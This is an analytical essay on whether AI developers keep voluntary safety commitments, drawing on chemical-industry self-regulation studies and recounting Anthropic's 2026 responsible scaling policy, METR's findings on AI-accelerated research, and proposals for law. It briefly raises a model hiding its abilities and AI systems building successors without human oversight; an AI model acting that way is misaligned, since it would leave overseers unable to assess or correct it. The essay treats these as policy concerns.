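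Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered each question for 16 companies, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

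The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent. Apple, which had joined a year after the first companies, scored 13 per cent. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. None met the standard for helping citizens to understand the technology.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure must be right if the paper's other details are. Three companies satisfied two of the three questions on weights, and none satisfied all three. Even if the other two companies that scored above zero had matched them, the average would have been only 20.8 per cent (5 × 66.7 ÷ 16).

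This commitment resembles Anthropic's most difficult recommendations, because good security is expensive and customers rarely see it. But the researchers measured only what companies disclosed, so a company could have had excellent security and scored zero because it didn't disclose it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Some of the companies that scored zero also mainly use other developers' models and have few model weights of their own to protect.

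The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, but they are also the largest developers, with more staff to write safety documents and more public attention, so the difference may have little to do with membership. The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, since companies got credit for work they might have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that each company report what it did to meet a commitment, and whether this differed from what it would otherwise have done.

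There is less evidence about the Seoul commitments, under which 16 companies initially agreed to publish safety frameworks. By March 2026, GovAI counted 12 companies worldwide with a framework like the RSP, including Anthropic, so at least four of the original 16 had not published a comparable one. But only a handful of developers had one before the summit. The commitments probably helped make such frameworks normal, but the count doesn't show whether companies follow them or would stop when their thresholds required it.

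### Thirty years of evidence from chemicals

The chemical industry has tried voluntary standards for much longer. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

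The codes told companies what to work on and let them choose their own targets. Companies graded themselves every year and sent the grades to the association, signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the grades. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone by 2000, when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the first large study of the codes' results.

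The study used government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. It weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

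In the second result, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, though it still pointed in the same direction. They advised caution about claiming that the programme had done harm, but were more confident that it had not sped up its members' progress.

A later study reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that the earlier researchers had not properly accounted for companies' reasons for joining. A company might join because it expected to have trouble cutting pollution, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. They also thought the earlier production data were unreliable.

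They therefore used the features of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Suppose a company joins partly because of political pressure on its New Jersey plant. This pressure affects whether its Louisiana plant belongs to the programme, but it should not directly affect how much that plant pollutes. The researchers could then estimate how membership affects the Louisiana plant's pollution separately from that plant's own reasons for joining. The method works only if lessons learned at one plant do not make it much cheaper to cut pollution at another.

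Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership did not reduce pollution on average. In several of their calculations, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 6 per cent a year, so joining would have cancelled more than a year of reductions. The programme did reduce pollution at a small group of plants.

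The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period covered by the first study, and it improved faster after Responsible Care began. The members improved no faster than before, so the acceleration came from the other companies. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew attention to companies outside it. If something similar happened in AI, a public standard could improve the behaviour of developers that had never accepted it. But other pressures on polluters also changed in those years, and their effects can't be separated from the programme's in the data.

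Self-regulation had more success in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that it greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute could report a bad plant to the government's nuclear regulator. It did so twice, and once the regulator ordered the plant to shut down. There were also few operators, and regulation protected them from much of the competition that chemical companies faced. King and Lenox draw on both industries to suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders".

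Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few, but they compete more fiercely than the chemical companies did. Outsiders could discover that Responsible Care had failed only because a law required factories to report their toxic emissions. Nobody publishes a comparable measure of how close each AI company came to a catastrophe, so a failing voluntary standard in AI could go unnoticed for longer.

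Responsible Care did little to reduce pollution, but Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out in *Management-Based Strategies* that it had much in common with the revised Clean Air Act that followed. Congress was revising the Act while the industry drew up its programme. The revised Act made companies list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a disaster might happen, and write and carry out a plan to prevent one. The state laws on frontier AI similarly require each company to write its own plan.

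Lawmakers may have learned from a weak voluntary programme what they could require, or the industry may have seen the law coming and tried to influence it. Nash found that trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public and the government saw as unsafe or untrustworthy. Critics of Responsible Care have called it a publicity effort to avoid regulation. A code may delay a law and still influence what it requires, so knowing the industry's motives is not enough to judge whether the public benefited.

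### When ideals change practice

Two theories about organisations make different predictions about recommendations that an organisation makes but doesn't follow. In 2012 the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell reviewed research on decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's policy and its practice. Decoupling is most likely when an organisation adopts a policy mainly to satisfy outsiders and few people check whether it complies.

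Bromley and Powell described a second gap, in which an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. A school might record every minute of teacher training without knowing whether the pupils learn more. Bromley and Powell expected this gap to grow as outsiders demanded more evidence of compliance, especially where the results that matter are hard to measure.

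The separation makes the first gap less likely, because Anthropic has removed promises from its company plan that it did not expect to keep. The second gap is a greater danger, because most entries in the plan are activities rather than results. The Illinois audits may make this worse if they reward complete paperwork, because developers would then have more reason to improve the parts of safety an auditor can tick off than to work on questions such as whether a model is hiding its abilities.

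A year later Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, who study corporate communication, defended some gaps between words and deeds in companies' statements on social responsibility. They used the term "aspirational talk" for public ideals that a company does not yet live up to. Such talk can raise expectations, and it gives employees and critics words they can use to demand better. If companies could announce only what they had already achieved, they might stop setting themselves difficult aims.

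A recommendation can work as an aspiration only if the people who announce it try to reach it and others can see and criticize how far they fall short. When a company uses its ideals to fend off criticism, it benefits from announcing them and has little reason to act on them.

Anthropic meets some of these conditions. It calls the recommendations its north star, must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it meets them, and lets employees raise safety concerns in public. These arrangements give critics much more material than the chemical industry's self-assessments did.

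But the recommendations are addressed to every frontier developer. If an employee asks why Anthropic lacks SL4 security, the company can therefore answer that the whole industry needs it and that Anthropic is waiting for a common rule. Under the old policy, the employee could have replied that Anthropic had promised comparable protection. The Roadmap partly makes up for this with dated security goals, but no public goal includes a date for reaching SL4.

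Anthropic could fix this without promising to pause by publishing the gap between its current security and SL4, an estimate of what closing it would cost, and a schedule for the parts it will finish. Lawmakers would then have an estimate of what the rule requires of a company that has begun to follow it, and they have been most willing to act on that kind of evidence.

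## Autumn 2026: what developers did themselves and what they asked of everyone

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". It urged the AI industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they go, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

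Admitting evaluators was therefore a company plan, and the other two steps were recommendations to the industry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz found the same division in the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. On his reading, the company would admit evaluators on its own but considered the rest pointless unless the whole industry took part.

Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed with it. A company can support a general call to slow down while giving up almost nothing, so its later schedule is better evidence of what it thinks.

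Anthropic's release schedule did not visibly change at first. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that, in a version of the prospectus Reuters had seen by late September, Anthropic told investors that new models drove its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Continuing to release models broke no promise, because Amodei had not said that Anthropic would slow down alone.

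### What METR found inside the company

On 5 November METR published two documents about Anthropic. One reviewed the section on automated research in the company's August Risk Report. The other described an 11-week investigation, from mid-August to late October, into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic had invited both the review and the investigation. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

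The investigators saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff numbers, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Their main measure was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on this index about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to extracts quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

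METR drew a more cautious conclusion from all its evidence. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then build better ones still.)

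Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If they were even roughly right, their productivity had risen far more than the pace of progress, which had only doubled. A threshold based on productivity would have been met much earlier than one based on the pace of progress, the measure Anthropic chose in April.

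Someone who looked only at released models could easily have missed the acceleration. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models that were better than anything the public had used. Mowshowitz says that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He thinks that without them, one could still argue that progress jumped once in the spring, with no lasting change in pace. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

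METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on its investigation, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might also provide "a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The second reason is a good one, since a safety report should not help rivals to speed up, but the cuts leave the public with METR's conclusions and very little of the evidence for them.

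### A doubling that may not be the doubling

METR's estimate did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic had said in its August Risk Report that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted report that the factor was 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the longer investigation and the RSP and thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

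Under the RSP, it is not enough for Anthropic to double its old rate of progress. It must also double the progress it would now expect without AI's help. Anthropic could meet the first condition and fail the second if its researchers would have sped up anyway.

METR's best guesses are that Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate and that AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase. If the old rate is 1, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 without AI, so its present rate of 2 is below the 2.4 needed to double that. With the same 80 per cent share, a present rate of *r* implies a rate without AI of 1 + 0.2(*r* − 1), and *r* is twice as large only when it reaches about 2.67, which is well inside the range METR considered possible.

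The result depends on what METR meant by 80 per cent and on how Anthropic estimates what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. If AI accounted for the whole speed-up, a present rate of 2 would be enough to meet the threshold. So two people could see the same private data, agree that progress had doubled and still disagree about whether the threshold had been met.

### Three versions of a prospectus

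Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. In the first version, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own research until afterwards. In the 2 November amendment, it added that this had happened before. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

In the version of 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It also removed the sentence saying it had not designated a current model. The day before, in its system card for the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card's assessment was of a single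 model, not of where the company's research is heading.

A company that waits for benchmark scores to show faster progress will act too late, because the research behind those scores is already finished by then. A forecast lets the company act sooner, but outsiders can hardly check it. METR listed forecasts for future models among the things that Anthropic's redactions kept it from communicating. Zinner points out that Anthropic does not say in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

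The new RSP may have encouraged this early admission, since making it no longer obliged Anthropic to pause. The prospectus is another possible explanation, because the risk of investor lawsuits gave Anthropic's lawyers their own reasons to disclose a threshold that the company was about to meet. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood under the RSP, but investors heard about the finding first.

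### What the RSP required next

The old RSP might have required a pause at this point. Version 3.4 requires only the company plan, and Anthropic had already reported success on two parts of it, the "moonshot" security projects and the jailbreak goal.

Other parts of Anthropic's plan were not due yet. Its deadline for establishing the records for "eyes on everything" was 1 January 2027, 52 days after it said it had met the threshold, and it had until July to make most of its security improvements. Meanwhile, it warned investors that it "may lose visibility" of some of its processes, which is the problem those records are meant to address. Anthropic had not missed a deadline, but its deadlines were fixed dates, and it met the threshold before they came.

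In the wording Zinner quotes from the filing, Anthropic says only that it is assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". It does not claim to have the strong safety argument that it recommends to every developer at this threshold. Under the RSP, Anthropic must discuss the recommendation in its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027.

The RSP's 30-day rule could require Anthropic to publish an analysis sooner if it decided that one of its unreleased models posed significantly greater risks. Two of the three models METR studied finished training after the period covered by the August report, so the rule might apply to them. Anthropic's finding of 10 November does not settle this because it does not name a model.

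The same gap affects outside review, which is required only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a *model* that Anthropic believes has crossed the threshold. A finding about future models does not seem to meet that condition. This is probably a drafting accident. Anthropic's definition of the threshold lets it rely on expectations, but its rule on reviews was written for a model that already exists. Anthropic can arrange a review anyway, or the LTBT can ask for one.

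Anthropic needs approval from the board and the LTBT only if it argues from marginal risk, so meeting the threshold did not by itself require their approval. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus raises doubt about how much that approval would be worth. He concludes that the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special share as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the LTBT.

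Appendix A, which contains Anthropic's conditional promises to delay, probably did not apply either. Anthropic might have met the first condition for being "in the lead", since it expected to have a highly capable model, but it would also have needed clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise to match careful rivals was even less likely to apply, because Anthropic would have needed strong evidence about the safety of every one of them.

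In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic said it was considering an update to the RSP to keep humans in control of how it develops frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. It also said it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Such an update could turn that expectation into a rule stricter than anything in the present company plan.

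### The delay and the proposals for law

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay, announcing that the company had delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns its basic abilities from large amounts of data. Amodei wanted to use the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

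Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from building more capable models to working on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. These are large efforts for a company that, by its own account, spent about 6 per cent of its AI research computing on safety in a sample week in July.

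Amodei also set out five principles for an American law. The table compares them with what Anthropic does without one.

| Subject | What Anthropic does itself | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| **Using new models for AI research** | Waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier; safety and security work is exempt | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend |
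| **Starting to train a model** | Delays its next pre-training run by at least six weeks | Regulators can block training if the risk is unacceptable |
| **Releasing a model** | Holds back the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse | Regulators can block release and also use inside the company |
| **Evaluators inside the company** | Has committed to admitting them | All frontier developers give them access much like an employee's |
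| **Outside testing** | Invites reviewers such as METR and can redact what they publish | Government agencies or organisations they license must test models |
| **Assessing risk** | Publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | Developers assess risks before training or internal use, and report serious incidents |
| **Dangerous capabilities** | Follows its company plan, with no general promise to stop | No training or deployment past set thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match |

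In nearly every row, Anthropic does a smaller or more flexible version of what it wants everyone to do. Amodei wants a law because one careless company could endanger the public, and he does not offer Anthropic's own measures as a substitute for one.

Between July and October, Anthropic finished a new internal model roughly every six weeks. If it kept that pace and always did its research with the newest model it was allowed to use, that model would be on average about 21 days old with no waiting period, 35 days old with the 14-day wait, and between 81 and 111 days old under the proposed law. With a legal wait of 60 days, researchers would always be one or two models behind the newest.

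A 14-day wait gives people a little more time to examine a model but probably slows research only slightly. The legal version would make a considerable difference because it would stop each model from helping to build the next one or two. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost that includes reactions to the essay, reports that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from getting out of control. Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

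The six-week delay is also modest beside METR's estimate. If Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks and then continued at twice its historical pace, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would still have produced as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace, or nearly 1.8 years' worth. But Amodei acknowledged in his notes that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

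Amodei called the delay "substantial" because of the competition. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half the lead. A company can evidently lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly slows the technology. This is the main reason supporters want a law, since a rule for everyone could slow the technology without changing who is ahead.

OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, while the promise to admit evaluators concerns OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI was still aiming to have, by March 2028, an AI system that can do research. A company can work towards such a system and ask for a limit on it without contradicting itself, but until a limit exists, its rivals will judge it by the system it is working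 towards.

### Whether Anthropic went beyond its commitments

Anthropic did more in the autumn than its policy required. The RSP did not oblige it to delay a training run, wait 14 days or move senior engineers to safety work. The company had also gone beyond its policy earlier in the year. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That delay began in February, the same month the company withdrew its promise to pause.

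When Calvin criticised Anthropic that autumn, Amodei replied with a list of other costly choices, including very aggressive filtering of biological questions and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of these choices. The record supports Karnofsky's hope that a company with a flexible policy will sometimes do more than it promised.

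However, Anthropic decided on the delay before it said, on 10 November, that it had met the threshold. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the second essay, points out that Anthropic had disclosed the delay 15 days earlier, in its prospectus of 26 October. The company wrote there that it had "recently" decided to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. Its leaders may well have seen the threshold coming, but there is no sign that the RSP made them delay.

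The commentary's main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original date and will not see pre-training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The writer does believe the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day wait has a similar weakness, because Anthropic exempts safety work and decides for itself which projects are safety work and which are capability research, although many could count as either.

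Evaluators inside the company could answer much of this. With an employee's access, they could see the training schedule, ask when and why it changed, and look up which model researchers used for which project. Bringing in such evaluators is the one measure Anthropic promised unconditionally in September, and it would make the company's later measures credible, provided the evaluators can publish what they find. METR's experience with redactions suggests that this condition deserves particular attention.

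People who think a developer should bind itself gained a new argument in autumn 2026. Anthropic had said that promising to pause alone was unwise, but it then delayed a training run for at least six weeks while its rivals carried on. It could have promised something similar in advance, for instance by committing not to begin pre-training a model of a certain size until specified protections for the weights were in place. The company's main objection was to a pause that might last for years, and this one would have lasted only as long as the security work.

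Amodei still rejects a longer pause. In the second essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes both remarks. Read literally, the second is a promise to stop alone, like the one Anthropic removed from its policy in February. But it depends entirely on what Anthropic believes and includes no threshold or test that an outsider could cite.

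The conditional promises played no visible part in this. In June, Anthropic had said that it would slow down if every rival did the same, which the writer at Tech Trenches called a pledge "that never has to be kept". The delay in November did not depend on rivals. The company acted only on the forms of restraint that it chose freely and could end at will.

### What rivals did meanwhile

The argument against one developer pausing alone depends on its rivals becoming more dangerous as a result. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". One reaction to Amodei's essay contrasted Google, which was apparently close to the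 goal, with Anthropic, which was asking the government to forbid it.

These releases are good evidence that Anthropic has close competitors, but only weak evidence that its delay affected what those competitors did. Companies take months to prepare a frontier model, and Anthropic first disclosed the delay less than four weeks before the last of the four came out. Google would almost certainly have released them anyway. It would be better evidence of rivals exploiting the delay if they brought training runs forward, cut their own safety work, or hired researchers who left Anthropic.

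Any loss of customers would also take time to appear, because the delayed model would not have been on sale for months. Anthropic released its current products as usual, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei announced the hold on general releases. That hold could cost the company revenue sooner than the pre-training delay, depending on how long the hold lasts.

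Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the second essay. An index provider was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forces some funds to buy, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. The day's trading does not support the idea that a short delay will lower a company's share price. But the prospectus gives investors good reason to fear a delay of a year.

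### Which law Anthropic is asking for

Amodei's five principles are much closer to Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations than anything in the state laws is. A regulator that could block training would meet the main demand of people like Wasil, who do not want companies to decide how much risk the public bears. It would also answer part of GovAI's criticism that Anthropic was doing too little to get common rules.

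Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that such a plan fails if the regulator does. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. He also thinks that rules for companies with large legal teams would let the incumbents write the rules and shut others out. The first objection applies to any agency with real power, and the usual safeguards are courts, published reasons and a right of appeal. The second is weaker against rules that cover only frontier models, since a small company would not face them until it could afford to train one. But the large developers would still have the most influence over the rules.

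The political prospects are poor in any case. Trump opposed the call to slow down, and his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared slow-moving governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If Congress took three years to adopt a 60-day wait, it would be too late to affect the models that Anthropic expected in November 2026.

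It is also somewhat unclear what Anthropic wants Congress to pass. A draft bill the company had shared with Congress leaked in the autumn. According to Calvin, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and set "an enormously high bar" for the federal government to block a developer's work. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because of the state laws it would have displaced. If Calvin read the draft correctly, a regulator would have found it very hard to use the power Amodei asked for in November.
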